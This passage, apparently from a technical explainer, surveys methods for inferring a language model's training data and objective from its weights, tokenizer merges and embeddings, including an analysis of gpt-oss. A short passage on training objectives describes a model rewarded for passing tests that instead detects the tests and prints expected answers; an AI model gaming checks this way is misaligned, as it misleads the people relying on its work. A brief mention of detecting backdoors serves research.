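# Inferring a model's training data and objective from its weights

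## What a weight file contains and what could be inferred from it

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training leaves a file of numbers, the weights that the network learned. Inferring a model's training data and objective from its weights means working backwards from that file to the text the model learned from, the training method, the behaviour or goal its developer was training it towards, and the earlier model it started from.

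The problem arises whenever someone has a model's weights but no record of how it was trained. Sometimes the weights were stolen or leaked, but more often the developer published them and kept the data private. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin et al., 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Anyone can download both R1 and the model that DeepSeek trained it from, but outsiders can only speculate about the data DeepSeek used for that training.

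In January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted files named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, people guessed that the model came from the French company Mistral because its prompt format matched Mistral's and its name might have stood for "Mistral quantised" (quantising means storing weights at lower precision). Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Meta's Llama 2. The guess was right, but it relied on labels that anyone could have written. Without Mensch's statement, the best remaining evidence would have been the values of the weights.

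### Inside the file

Most openly released models come in a format called safetensors, whose layout is described in Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists every array of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The header may also have a field of free text. Everything after the header is raw numbers. GGUF, another common format, has more room for description. Under the naming convention in Debian's *gguf.md*, even the filename should include the base model, size and fine-tune.

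The weight file usually sits in a folder with other files. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) lists the typical contents: a readme, a configuration file, the files of the tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model processes), the weights in one or more pieces, and sometimes custom Python code. The configuration file records the architecture. Modular's *Read a Hugging Face model config* uses the example of TinyLlama, a small open model whose configuration file lists 22 layers, a hidden size of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That file contains no training settings, such as the learning rate, and no information about the training data.

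If the configuration file is missing, an investigator can rebuild much of it. Repeated array names show the number of layers, and the shapes show the widths. TinyLlama's table of token embeddings, with one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry, must have 32,000 rows and 2,048 columns. Other facts leave no array behind. The activation function, the simple non-linear formula that a network applies between its layers, is one of them, and Modular warns that close variants of the same function produce only a subtle drift in the outputs, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed. In the forum thread *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant suggested trying each standard activation function in turn and running benchmarks. Another put the work of reconstructing a frontier model from a bare list of named arrays at anywhere from many person-months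 to millions of person-years, depending on how many unpublished design ideas went into it. (The same thread points out that a thief who can take the weights can probably take some of the code too.)

The configuration file can also mislead by omission. Qwen3, an open model, has a configuration almost identical to Llama's, but its code applies an extra normalisation step inside the attention layers that the configuration omits. jifengwu2k also notes that array names are only conventions until a program interprets them. An investigator who suspects deception should therefore treat names, free text and configuration as claims by whoever saved the file.

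### How training produces the numbers

Training can be written as a map from ingredients to weights:

$$\theta_f = T(D, L, \theta_0, s)$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $L$ is the loss function (a formula that scores how badly the model does on an example), and $\theta_0$ is the starting weights. $s$ is the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples, and $\theta_f$ is the final weights. The investigator has $\theta_f$ and wants to infer $D$, $L$ or $\theta_0$.

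The map runs in small steps. For a handful of examples, called a batch, the training program computes the gradient: one number per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the step as

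$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{i=1}^{b} \frac{\partial L(x_i; w_t)}{\partial w}$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Even a full record of the ingredients does not fix the result to the last digit. Computer addition of decimals depends slightly on the order of the terms, and Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that software may pick a different order on each run. Two runs of one recipe end up very close together, but not identical.

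Developers usually start with a base model, which someone has already trained on a large amount of text, rather than with random weights. They then fine-tune it, i.e. train it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. The weight change, $\Delta W$, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's. It is the sum of all the fine-tuning steps, so it contains the combined effect of the fine-tuning data but not a record of the individual steps.

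Many fine-tunes circulate as LoRA adapters, small add-ons that store the weight change of each array as a product of two thin matrices:

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r} B A$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. For a 2,048 by 2,048 array, a full weight change has about 4.2 million entries, while the two thin matrices with $r = 16$ have 65,536 in total. An investigator can get $\Delta W$ from an adapter without any subtraction, but can't run the adapter without the base model. The adapter's configuration file often names that model, but Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* only recommends the entry, so someone who wants to hide the base model can leave it out.

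Since a weight change has millions of entries, most methods summarise it first. The usual tool is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k \, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each singular vector $v_k$ is a direction in the layer's input, and each $u_k$ is a direction in its output. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the change maps $v_k$ to $u_k$. A rank-16 LoRA adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per array. The square root of the sum of the squared singular values gives the overall size of the change.

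### Four things people call the objective

"Training objective" has at least four meanings, and a method that recovers one of them may not help recover the others. For example, when a developer fine-tunes a model to write programs, the task is programming.

Each training method has its own loss function, which is the objective in the narrow technical sense. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example programs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes preferred programs more likely relative to rejected ones, and reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on scores given to its own attempts.

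The target behaviour is what the developer hopes to see after training, such as well-commented code or a refusal to write malware. If the developer used RL, the reward is the rule that scored the model's outputs. It might give one point whenever a program passes its tests.

In practice, a model can earn its reward exactly as specified without learning the target behaviour. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes tests could write a program that detects the tests and prints the expected answers. The term "goal" is even less precise, since people use it both for the reward and for whatever the finished model's behaviour tends to bring about. Different rewards can also lead to the same behaviour, which limits how precisely anyone can recover the reward.

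### What the investigator holds besides the weights

Questions about training data also differ in how specific they are. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) distinguishes membership inference (was this example in the training set?), property inference (what was true of the training set as a whole?) and dataset inference (which dataset was it?). Which of these questions an investigator can answer depends on what they have besides the weights.

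*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) uses the standard terms for access to an unknown model. White-box access means access to the weights, grey-box access means access to the activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing a text), and black-box access means access to the outputs. Someone with the complete file and working code has all three. A weights-only method uses only the stored numbers and never runs the unknown model.

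These labels don't indicate whether an investigator has other resources that matter: the base model, candidate texts to test, and reference models, which the investigator trained with known data and objectives for comparison. The table lists the usual requirements.

| Question | Run the unknown model? | Base model? | Candidate texts? | Reference models? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the architecture? | no | no | no | no |
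| Was it built from a particular earlier model? | no | yes, the suspected one | no | sometimes |
| What method or target behaviour shaped the fine-tuning? | no | yes | no | yes |
| What subject was the fine-tuning data about? | no, but it helps | yes | no | yes |
| In what proportions were the sources mixed? | yes | yes | yes | for better accuracy |
| Was this text in the training data? | yes | sometimes | yes | often |

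Only the first row needs the weights and nothing else. Many methods that their inventors describe as working from weights alone also need a base model or reference models. Rane infers the subject of a fine-tune's training data "from the artifact alone", but the classifier was trained on 36 reference fine-tunes, all made from one small base model with the same training recipe. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, recover the mixture of a fine-tuning dataset "directly from its released weights", but they also use the base model, a set of labelled texts from the same source as the training data and, in the more accurate version, a batch of fine-tunes with known mixtures. Morris and colleagues assume they have the base model, a program to run the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and the number of training steps. All three papers state these requirements,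 which are reasonable for a public fine-tune of a public model but much less so for a stolen file whose base model is unknown.

More direct access to a model does not guarantee a better answer either. Rane expected accuracy to fall from weights to activations to outputs. Instead, a classifier choosing among five subjects, with chance at 20%, scored 42% from weights, 61% from activations and 64% from outputs on datasets it had never seen. The weights result is uncertain because the confidence interval, after Rane allowed for repeated runs on the same dataset, ran from 19% to 64%, which includes chance. Rane's likely explanation for the low score is that the weight summaries kept the singular values but discarded the singular vectors, so the result probably reflects the limits of those summaries more than what the weights contain.

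A correct answer can also come from outside the file. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* argues that if the investigator's tool is a language model, a correct guess at the dataset doesn't prove that the tool read anything from the weights, because the model has already learned which public datasets are popular.

### Why working backwards is hard

Huang and colleagues contrast the forward problem, from data to model, with the inverse problem, from model to data. The forward problem takes a lot of compute but is well defined, because running the training program on its inputs produces the weights. The inverse problem may have no unique answer, for two reasons.

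Different datasets can yield the same weights. Each training step uses only the average gradient over a batch, and different batches can have the same average gradient. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and its loss on a data point $x$ is $\frac{1}{2}(w - x)^2$. The gradient is $w - x$. A batch containing 1 and 3 gives an average gradient of $w - 2$, and so does a batch containing 0 and 4, so both batches move the weight to the same value. Thudi and colleagues extend this to real networks by replacing training examples with others that produce nearly the same steps. They conclude that no one can prove from the final weights that a given example was absent from the training data.

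Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. Suliman and colleagues measured how closely such substitute batches reproduce the original steps. The mismatch was often several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary noise between repeat runs, so a verifier would catch the substitution. But the verifier has the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from before and after each step and the batch that supposedly connects them, while an investigator with only the final file has no such record.

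Weights can reveal properties of the whole dataset even when the individual examples are ambiguous. In the toy model above, the weight settles at the average of the data, so it gives the exact average but not the individual data points. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) reports a similar result for a model of children's test scores. Exact reconstruction was impossible, but the number of children and the mean and variance of their scores could be worked out.

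The other reason is that different weights can compute the same function. Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output $y$:

$$h_1 = \max(0, 2x), \quad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \quad y = 3h_1 + 5h_2$$

The file stores the incoming weights as (2, −1) and the outgoing weights as (3, 5). Swapping the two hidden units changes these to (−1, 2) and (5, 3). Each position in the file now holds a different number, but the network gives the same output for every input, because the swap only changes the order of the terms in a sum. An input of 1 still gives 6, and an input of −1 still gives 5. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this permutation symmetry.

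A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ such orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the minimum for a simple network of several layers as the product $n_1! \times n_2! \times \dots \times n_L!$. TinyLlama has 5,632 units in the middle of each feed-forward block, so the number of equivalent orderings for just one block has more than 18,000 digits. Networks also have continuous symmetries. In the tiny network, doubling the incoming weight 2 and halving the outgoing weight 3 would leave the output unchanged. LoRA adapters have the same freedom, since many pairs $B$ and $A$ multiply to the same $\Delta W$, which is a good reason to analyse the product rather than the two factors.

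Subtracting one model's weights from another's makes sense only when their units correspond. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and normally changes them only a little, so unit 17 in the base model is still unit 17 in the fine-tuned model. Two models that began from different random numbers have no such correspondence, and subtracting them gives mostly noise. The same happens with a copy whose owner shuffled the units to disguise its origin. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing field that treats trained weights as a kind of data. Much of that work develops methods that ignore irrelevant differences such as the order of units.

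### Measuring success

Because there is no unique answer to compute, a method must be judged by its results on models whose training history is known. For yes-or-no questions, the common measure is AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For estimated quantities, it is mean absolute error, the average size of the gap between the estimate and the true value.

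Mean absolute error is hard to interpret without a baseline. Huang and colleagues report an average of 0.046 on BERT and 0.104 on GPT-2, two small language models from the late 2010s. Guessing that every source had an equal share would have scored 0.154, so the GPT-2 result is a modest improvement and the BERT result a large one. The baseline also depends on the number of sources. An equal-shares guess scored 0.220 with three sources and 0.069 with ten, so an error of 0.07 would be much better than guessing with three sources but no better with ten.

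A detector used to support accusations should be judged by its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it wrongly flags. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 100 of 10,000 models that should not be flagged. Even a detector with a high AUC can make this many errors, because AUC averages over every threshold, including ones far too lax to use in court.

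## What the tokenizer and token embeddings show about pretraining text

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a large and general body of text. Developers rarely publish that text, but they usually publish the tokenizer, because users need it to run the model. The tokenizer is itself trained on text. An investigator can examine it together with the token embeddings in the weight file to learn something about pretraining before running the model.

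### Reading proportions from the order of merges

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Most developers choose the tokens by byte-pair encoding (BPE), which first splits sample text into words and the words into single bytes. It then counts every pair of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, adds that merge to a list and counts again. For example, if "th" and "e" are the most frequent pair at some point, "the" becomes a token. BPE stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

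Each entry in the merge list records the pair that was most frequent at that point in the tokenizer's training. Hayase, Liu and colleagues point out in *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) that the 52nd merge in OpenAI's GPT-4o tokenizer joins a semicolon to a line break, which indicates that the tokenizer's training data contained a lot of computer code.

An invented example shows how merges become proportions. Suppose the text was a mixture of English and code, with English making up a share $a$. At some step, the semicolon pair occurs 2 times per thousand in English and 20 in code, while "t" followed by "h" occurs 30 times in English and 5 in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then

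$$2a + 20(1-a) \ge 30a + 5(1-a)$$

so English made up at most 35% of the text. At another step, "i" followed by "n" (25 in English, 10 in code) beat a pair of spaces (1 in English, 22 in code), so English made up at least 33%. Two merges are enough to fix the share almost exactly.

Hayase and colleagues extend this to any number of categories. Let $\alpha_i$ be the share of category $i$, and let $c_i(p, t)$ be how often pair $p$ occurs in that category just before merge $t$. The pair's frequency in the whole mixture is then

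$$F_t(p) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, c_i(p, t)$$

and the pair $m_t$ that the tokenizer merged at that step must satisfy $F_t(m_t) \ge F_t(p)$ for every other pair $p$. The investigator gets the counts from sample text for each category. Since samples never match the original text exactly, some of the inequalities conflict, and a linear programme finds the shares that violate them least in total.

The method was accurate on tokenizers with known mixtures. With ten natural languages, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points, compared with 12 for random guessing. The error rose to about 1.3 points with five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which were harder to separate because they share a vocabulary. With ten languages, the error was about 1.7 points when the tokenizers were trained on web text but the samples came from Wikipedia.

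Hayase and colleagues then studied commercial tokenizers. They estimated that code made up 63% of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, and that the share of non-English text rose from 3% for GPT-3.5 to 39% for GPT-4o. Llama 3's tokenizer is harder to interpret because its first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's, which makes them evidence about OpenAI's text. Only the 27,744 merges that Meta added can be evidence about Meta's own text.

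A developer may also train the tokenizer and the model on different text. Meta reported that web crawls made up 82% of the first LLaMA model's pretraining data and books 4.5%. From the tokenizer's merge list, Hayase and colleagues estimated 11% web text and 23% books. They suspect that Meta used a separate, book-heavy sample for the tokenizer. Some of the gap may be error, because the method is worst at telling kinds of English text apart, but its errors in tests were far smaller than the roughly 70-point gap in web text.

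Developers could make this analysis harder by withholding the tokenizer's merge list. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) argues that a tokenizer can run without one. Developers would probably also have to renumber the vocabulary, because token numbers normally follow the order of merges.

### What individual tokens add

In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used token numbers to estimate how common particular strings were. A low number means that the string was merged early and was therefore frequent. They fitted the relationship between token number and frequency on public datasets. When they tested it on mC4, a public web dataset, they estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was spam or similar junk, compared with a true figure of 2.14%.

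Zhang and colleagues also had experts label the Chinese tokens of more than two characters in GPT-4o's vocabulary. The experts classed 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly with gambling and pornography. Zhang and colleagues used the ID of one such token to estimate that pages related to a single adult-film actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training text. This estimate is rough at best, given the error on mC4, and nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

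Individual tokens can also help show whether a tokenizer's training data included a whole website's text. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) compared a tokenizer with reference tokenizers they had trained with and without each site's text. Merge order helped little because one site barely changes it. Looking for distinctive tokens worked better, with an AUC of 0.771 for a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens.

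*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (Jain, Upman and Gowda, 2026) raised that to 0.875 by measuring how much of a site's text falls on tokens that are rare among the reference tokenizers. Rare tokens are useful evidence because a rare string may reach the threshold for becoming a token only if the site is in the data, while a common string would reach it anyway. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method found 37% of the sites that were in the data. Both teams assumed that the investigator can sample similar text and copy the tokenizer's training procedure. Even then, a positive result is evidence about the tokenizer's training data, not the model's.

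### Tokens that the model rarely saw

The embeddings give a partial check on whether the model was trained on the same text as its tokenizer. For each token in a text, the model looks up an input embedding, which is that token's row in the embedding table. The model scores each possible next token using that token's row in a second table, the output matrix. Some models use one table for both, which is called tied embeddings.

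In a model with separate tables, the gradient changes an input row only when its token appears in the batch. Otherwise the only thing that can change the row is weight decay, a rule that shrinks weights slightly at every step. If the learning rate is $\eta$ and the decay strength is $\lambda$, a row $e_0$ whose token never appears becomes

$$e_n = (1 - \eta\lambda)^n e_0$$

after $n$ steps. With $\eta = 0.0003$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, 100,000 steps reduce it to about 5% of its original length.

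Output rows are different because every training step lowers the scores of incorrect tokens. Tokens that are never the correct answer therefore all receive similar updates, and their rows end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, turned these two patterns into a detector. For models with separate tables, they rank tokens by the length of the input row. For models with tied embeddings, they average the rows of tokens known to be unused and rank the other tokens by how closely their rows point in that direction. Both rankings use only the weights, but Land and Bartolo then run the model on the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They confirm a token as under-trained if the model gives it less than a 1% chance even when the prompt calls for repeating it.

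Land and Bartolo checked the rankings against OLMo v1.7, an open model whose developers could supply how many times each token occurred in training. The embedding measures tracked those counts across ten orders of magnitude. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of them were in the top 2% of the rankings.

Their results show that a model can have many more under-trained tokens when its tokenizer was trained on different data. GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokenizer and the model on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and had 178.

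Most later detectors also run the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists GlitchHunter, which looks for clusters of embeddings; GlitchProber, which examines activations; and GlitchMiner, which searches for tokens that make the model most uncertain. Miyashita's own method uses only the output matrix. It applies a singular value decomposition and finds the tokens that score highest in each direction.

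In Google's Gemma 2, the most tightly grouped tokens were words spelled with the long s (ſ) of old printed books. Miyashita concluded that Google's pretraining data included many historical documents. But the grouping may instead mean that these tokens were rare in that data. Land and Bartolo had found that many long-s tokens in the first Gemma models, which have tied embeddings, were under-trained, and by their account, the embeddings of tokens that rarely appear in training end up pointing the same way. The old books might have been in the tokenizer's training data but mostly missing from the model's.

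### The analysis of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the pretraining data only as trillions of tokens of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The models use an extended version of GPT-4o's tokenizer, and GPT-5 uses the same base vocabulary. Finke looked for more detail in the weights in *What does GPT-OSS tell us about OpenAI's training data?* (September 2025).

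The analysis began with the input embeddings, a table of 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns. (The model card lists 1.16 billion embedding parameters, twice the size of that table, so the input and output tables are separate.) For each row $e_v$, Finke computed the length, or norm:

$$\|e_v\| = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{2880} e_{v,j}^2}$$

A histogram of the norms showed a separate group of about 936 tokens with norms near 2. These were mainly reserved tokens, along with some bytes that never occur in valid text and one garbled byte sequence. Finke inferred that they had not appeared in training. This is expected for reserved tokens, but it shows that unused rows in this model have norms near 2.

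The longest embedding rows had norms above 200. Among English tokens, the longest rows included " accordingly", " code" and "The". Finke suggested that a last stage of reinforcement learning on code might explain the reasoning and programming words, but a long row has too many possible causes to establish that. Among tokens with non-English characters, the longest rows included Abkhaz words and many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic sites. One phrase, meaning "daily good lottery", had a norm of 207. If the model had never seen these phrases, their norms should have been near 2.

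Finke then switched from examining weights to prompting models, sending 50 of the high-norm Chinese tokens to three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models, four times each, and asking for a translation and the language. A model receives such a phrase as a single token, without its individual characters, so it can translate the phrase reliably only if it learned the meaning in training. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, the full GPT-5 was right all four times on 18 and wrong all four times on 19. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, always answered correctly.

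Finally, Finke counted how often each phrase appeared on GitHub and found that models tended to recognise the phrases with more hits (a rank correlation of 0.448). Some of the hits were spam, and others were lists of strings for content filters to block. Finke concluded that OpenAI had trained the models on phrases from adult websites, and saw weak evidence that some of the training text came from GitHub.

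| Finding | Where the evidence came from |
| --- | --- |
| Gambling and pornographic phrases are single tokens | the public tokenizer |
| Their input rows look nothing like those of unused tokens | the gpt-oss weights |
| GPT-5 understands some of them | questions to GPT-5 |
| The phrases that models recognise are more common on GitHub | web searches |

GPT-5's weights are not public, so the claim about GPT-5 is based on its answers. Finke used the weights of gpt-oss to help choose which tokens to ask about.

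The evidence also doesn't show that OpenAI collected pages from adult websites. The text could also have come from GitHub or ordinary web pages. Zhang and colleagues found a Chinese news site in mC4 with spam at the top and bottom of its text, including one gambling phrase repeated 67 times. Finke acknowledged that a phrase with many hits on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too.

### Does the inference hold up?

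The high input norms and the correct translations are both evidence that the model was trained on at least some of the phrases. On their own, the junk tokens might reflect only the text used to build the tokenizer, because OpenAI made this vocabulary for GPT-4o and reused it.

Miyashita's analysis of gpt-oss-120b gives each token a score that roughly measures the length of its output row. The average token scored 9.95, while reserved tokens scored about 0.63 and a dense group of Chinese gambling phrases about 0.87. This suggests that the model almost never had to predict the gambling phrases. In ordinary pretraining, a model has to predict nearly every token it reads, so the input and output tables seem to conflict. A small number of occurrences might explain both results if each one moved an input row a long way, but that is a guess. It is safest to treat a high input norm as evidence of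 some exposure, but not as a reliable measure of how much. GPT-5's failure on 19 tokens with high norms is also consistent with this.

The other objection is that many developers don't apply weight decay to embeddings, and the pretraining section of OpenAI's model card doesn't mention it. Land and Bartolo found that input norms did not work as a detector for OLMo v1, whose developers used no weight decay. They found that norms still worked for GPT-NeoX, whose developers applied decay only to rows in use, though the unused rows were not near zero.

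For gpt-oss, the objection only slightly weakens the main inference. Without decay, an unused row would keep its random starting values. The reserved tokens are known to be unused, so an investigator can compare other rows with theirs whatever caused the low norms. But the objection rules out another of Finke's ideas, estimating the number of training steps from how far the unused rows had shrunk, because that calculation requires both the decay strength and the learning rate.

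Even a sound inference of this kind applies only to strings that happen to be tokens, and it seldom identifies their source. Land and Bartolo traced several strange tokens in StarCoder2, an open coding model, to single files, including a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. They could do this because the developers had published the tokenizer's training data. With only a tokenizer and weights, an investigator may find a trained embedding for a phrase but can't tell which of the many documents containing that phrase the developer used. Testing whether a particular document was in the training data requires membership inference on the model itself.

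## Classifiers trained to read the weights of other networks

Each row of an embedding table belongs to a known token, so an investigator knows what each row represents. The other arrays in a weight file have no such labels. Some researchers train a second network to find patterns in these arrays instead of interpreting the numbers by hand.

Researchers first train many reference models with different known settings, such as the dataset, the optimiser or the scheme for choosing the starting weights. They then train a second network, called a meta-classifier, to predict one of these settings from a reference model's weights. Finally, they give the meta-classifier the weights of a network it was not trained on. A meta-classifier can also learn to predict a result of training, such as the network's accuracy.

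### Facts about a whole training set

The method dates back to Ateniese, Felici and colleagues' *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (2013). They were interested in trade secrets, such as training data that may explain why one company's speech recogniser outperforms rivals that use the same algorithm. They built some training sets with a chosen property and some without it, trained a classifier on each, and then trained a decision tree (a chain of simple tests) to tell the two groups of classifiers apart. They used this method to infer the accent of the speakers in a speech recogniser's training data, and whether an internet-traffic classifier had been trained on a certain kind of traffic.

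These were easy cases. Neither target was a neural network, and the training sets were so biased that the resulting classifiers would probably have been poor products. Ateniese and colleagues did not test any commercial system because they couldn't get legal permission.

Ganju (2018), in *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, extended this kind of property inference to deep neural networks, using only their weights and architecture. The tests used US census records, images of handwritten digits and synthetic data, and the properties included dataset bias and training conditions.

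Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define success by means of a game. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its own emails, and either 50% or 80% of them are negative in tone. The investigator gets the filter and guesses which. The investigator's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \left| \Pr[\text{guess } 80 \mid \text{truth } 80] - \Pr[\text{guess } 80 \mid \text{truth } 50] \right|$$

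If a reader outputs "80%" for 90% of the filters trained on the more negative emails and for 30% of the others, its advantage is 0.6. Random guessing has an advantage of zero.

According to Suri and Evans, most earlier successes involved "toy-like" classifiers and training sets that differed greatly from each other, often with one group missing entirely. They extended Ganju's approach to larger convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and found that most of the useful information was in one or a few layers. In some settings, reading the weights revealed about as much as a sample of dozens of training records would have. But simple tests that used only the model's outputs often did about as well, so reading the weights may add little for an investigator who can run the model.

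Both studies mostly used questions with two possible answers. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) divided a group's possible share of the training data into as many as 20 classes, and found that accuracy fell as the classes became narrower.

### Sixteen thousand image classifiers

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), in *Classifying the classifier*, asked which training settings leave traces in the weights, and where. They trained 16,000 small convolutional networks to classify images. The main group of 13,000 had randomly chosen architectures, and the other 3,000 shared one architecture. The networks had between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights. They saved each network at 20 points in its training, which gave 320,000 snapshots. They picked the settings at random for every network, so that a classifier reading the weights could not infer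 one setting from another. They left out networks that had failed to learn, which were about a fifth of the main group.

Two kinds of classifier were compared on the networks with a shared architecture. The first was a deep network with about 11 million weights of its own, which took in all 92,868 weights of each network as one long list. The second was a linear classifier that took in 480 numbers per network. These were statistics such as the mean, the variance and several percentiles, calculated for each kind of weight in each layer, both from the weights and from the differences between neighbouring weights.

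The deep reader predicted five of the six settings with what Eilertsen and colleagues call "fairly high accuracy". The exception was batch size. They give the accuracies as bar charts without percentages, but random guessing would have been right 20% of the time for the dataset, 33% for the optimiser, and 25% for the activation function or starting scheme. The simple reader was not far behind, especially on the dataset, optimiser and activation function. Its coefficients also show which weights it relied on:

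| Setting | Options | Most useful weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | five sets of small images | filters in the first convolutional layer |
| Optimiser | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | biases (added constants) in the convolutional layers |
| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | running averages stored in the later, fully connected layers |
| Starting scheme | constant, random normal, two versions of Glorot | no particular layer |

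A plausible explanation for the dataset result is that the filters in the first layer detect edges, so the differences between neighbouring filter weights depend on how sharp the edges in the training images are. The simple reader did worse when it had only statistics for the whole network.

Eilertsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on just 5,000 consecutive weights, taken from a random place in networks of varying architecture. This was about 5% of an average network, and the deep classifiers still performed well. The initialisation scheme was the easiest setting to recognise, even after training had finished. This may be partly because some of the schemes were crude, such as setting every weight to 0.1, and a developer would be unlikely to use them today. The activation function and optimiser were also generally easier to recognise than the dataset, which is a drawback for an investigator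 mainly interested in the data.

Parts of the network not listed in the table also contain evidence. In a preliminary experiment, Eilertsen and colleagues removed the biases and normalisation weights before giving a network to the classifier. Accuracy barely changed, so most of the information was also present in the filters and the main weight matrices.

### Networks whose units are in a different order

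Eilertsen and colleagues fed weights to their classifiers in the order they were stored. That order is arbitrary, as the two-unit example in the first section showed, so a classifier that treats it as meaningful has to learn separately that each of the many reorderings is the same network.

The simplest remedy is to sort the units. In the two-unit network, one unit has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has −1 and 5. If the investigator always lists the unit with the smaller incoming weight first, both versions of the file become (−1, 5), (2, 3). One weakness is that a tiny change can reverse the order of two units with nearly equal incoming weights.

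Another remedy is to treat the units as a set. The reader applies the same learned function $\phi$ to each unit's weights $w_i$ and adds up the results:

$$z = \sum_i \phi(w_i)$$

The order of terms doesn't affect a sum, so every reordering gives the same $z$. Ganju compared sorted lists, graphs and sets. All three helped the classifier extract more information, and sets helped the most.

*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) instead reorders every network to match one reference network as closely as possible. Its system, SANE, then cuts the weights into pieces of fixed size and processes several consecutive pieces at a time, so it can handle networks of different sizes. SANE matched the best earlier methods at predicting properties such as accuracy on networks with a few thousand weights, but was only comparable to simpler baselines on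 networks with about 12 million. Its clearest gains were in generating new weights, which is of little use to an investigator.

An equivariant reader builds the symmetry into its own layers. If the units of the input network change order, the reader's intermediate results change order in the same way, and a final sum or average removes the order altogether. (The best available result for such a reader concerns a different symmetry, in LoRA adapters.)

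Probing avoids the problem by running the unknown network, so it is not a weights-only method. The classifier learns a set of inputs, feeds them to the network and classifies the outputs, which don't depend on the order of the hidden units. The survey by Han and colleagues lists several probing methods, and Suri and Evans cite one that detected hidden backdoors.

### The ambiguity in LoRA adapters

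LoRA adapters have an ambiguity of their own, since many pairs of $B$ and $A$ multiply to the same weight change. Leaving out the scaling constant, $\Delta W = BA$, and for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $G$,

$$(BG)(G^{-1}A) = B(GG^{-1})A = BA$$

so the pair $BG$ and $G^{-1}A$ gives exactly the same weight change as $B$ and $A$. For example, with rank 1 and $G = 10$,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 20 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 2 \\ 12 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

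At higher ranks, $G$ can also mix the columns of $B$. A classifier that takes in $B$ and $A$ directly may therefore receive completely different inputs for two adapters that compute the same function.

Multiplying out $BA$ would remove the ambiguity but create a very large matrix for every layer. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, get the same information from the thin matrices. They first apply a QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of length one ($Q$) and a small matrix of coefficients ($R$):

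$$B = Q_B R_B, \qquad A^{\top} = Q_A R_A$$

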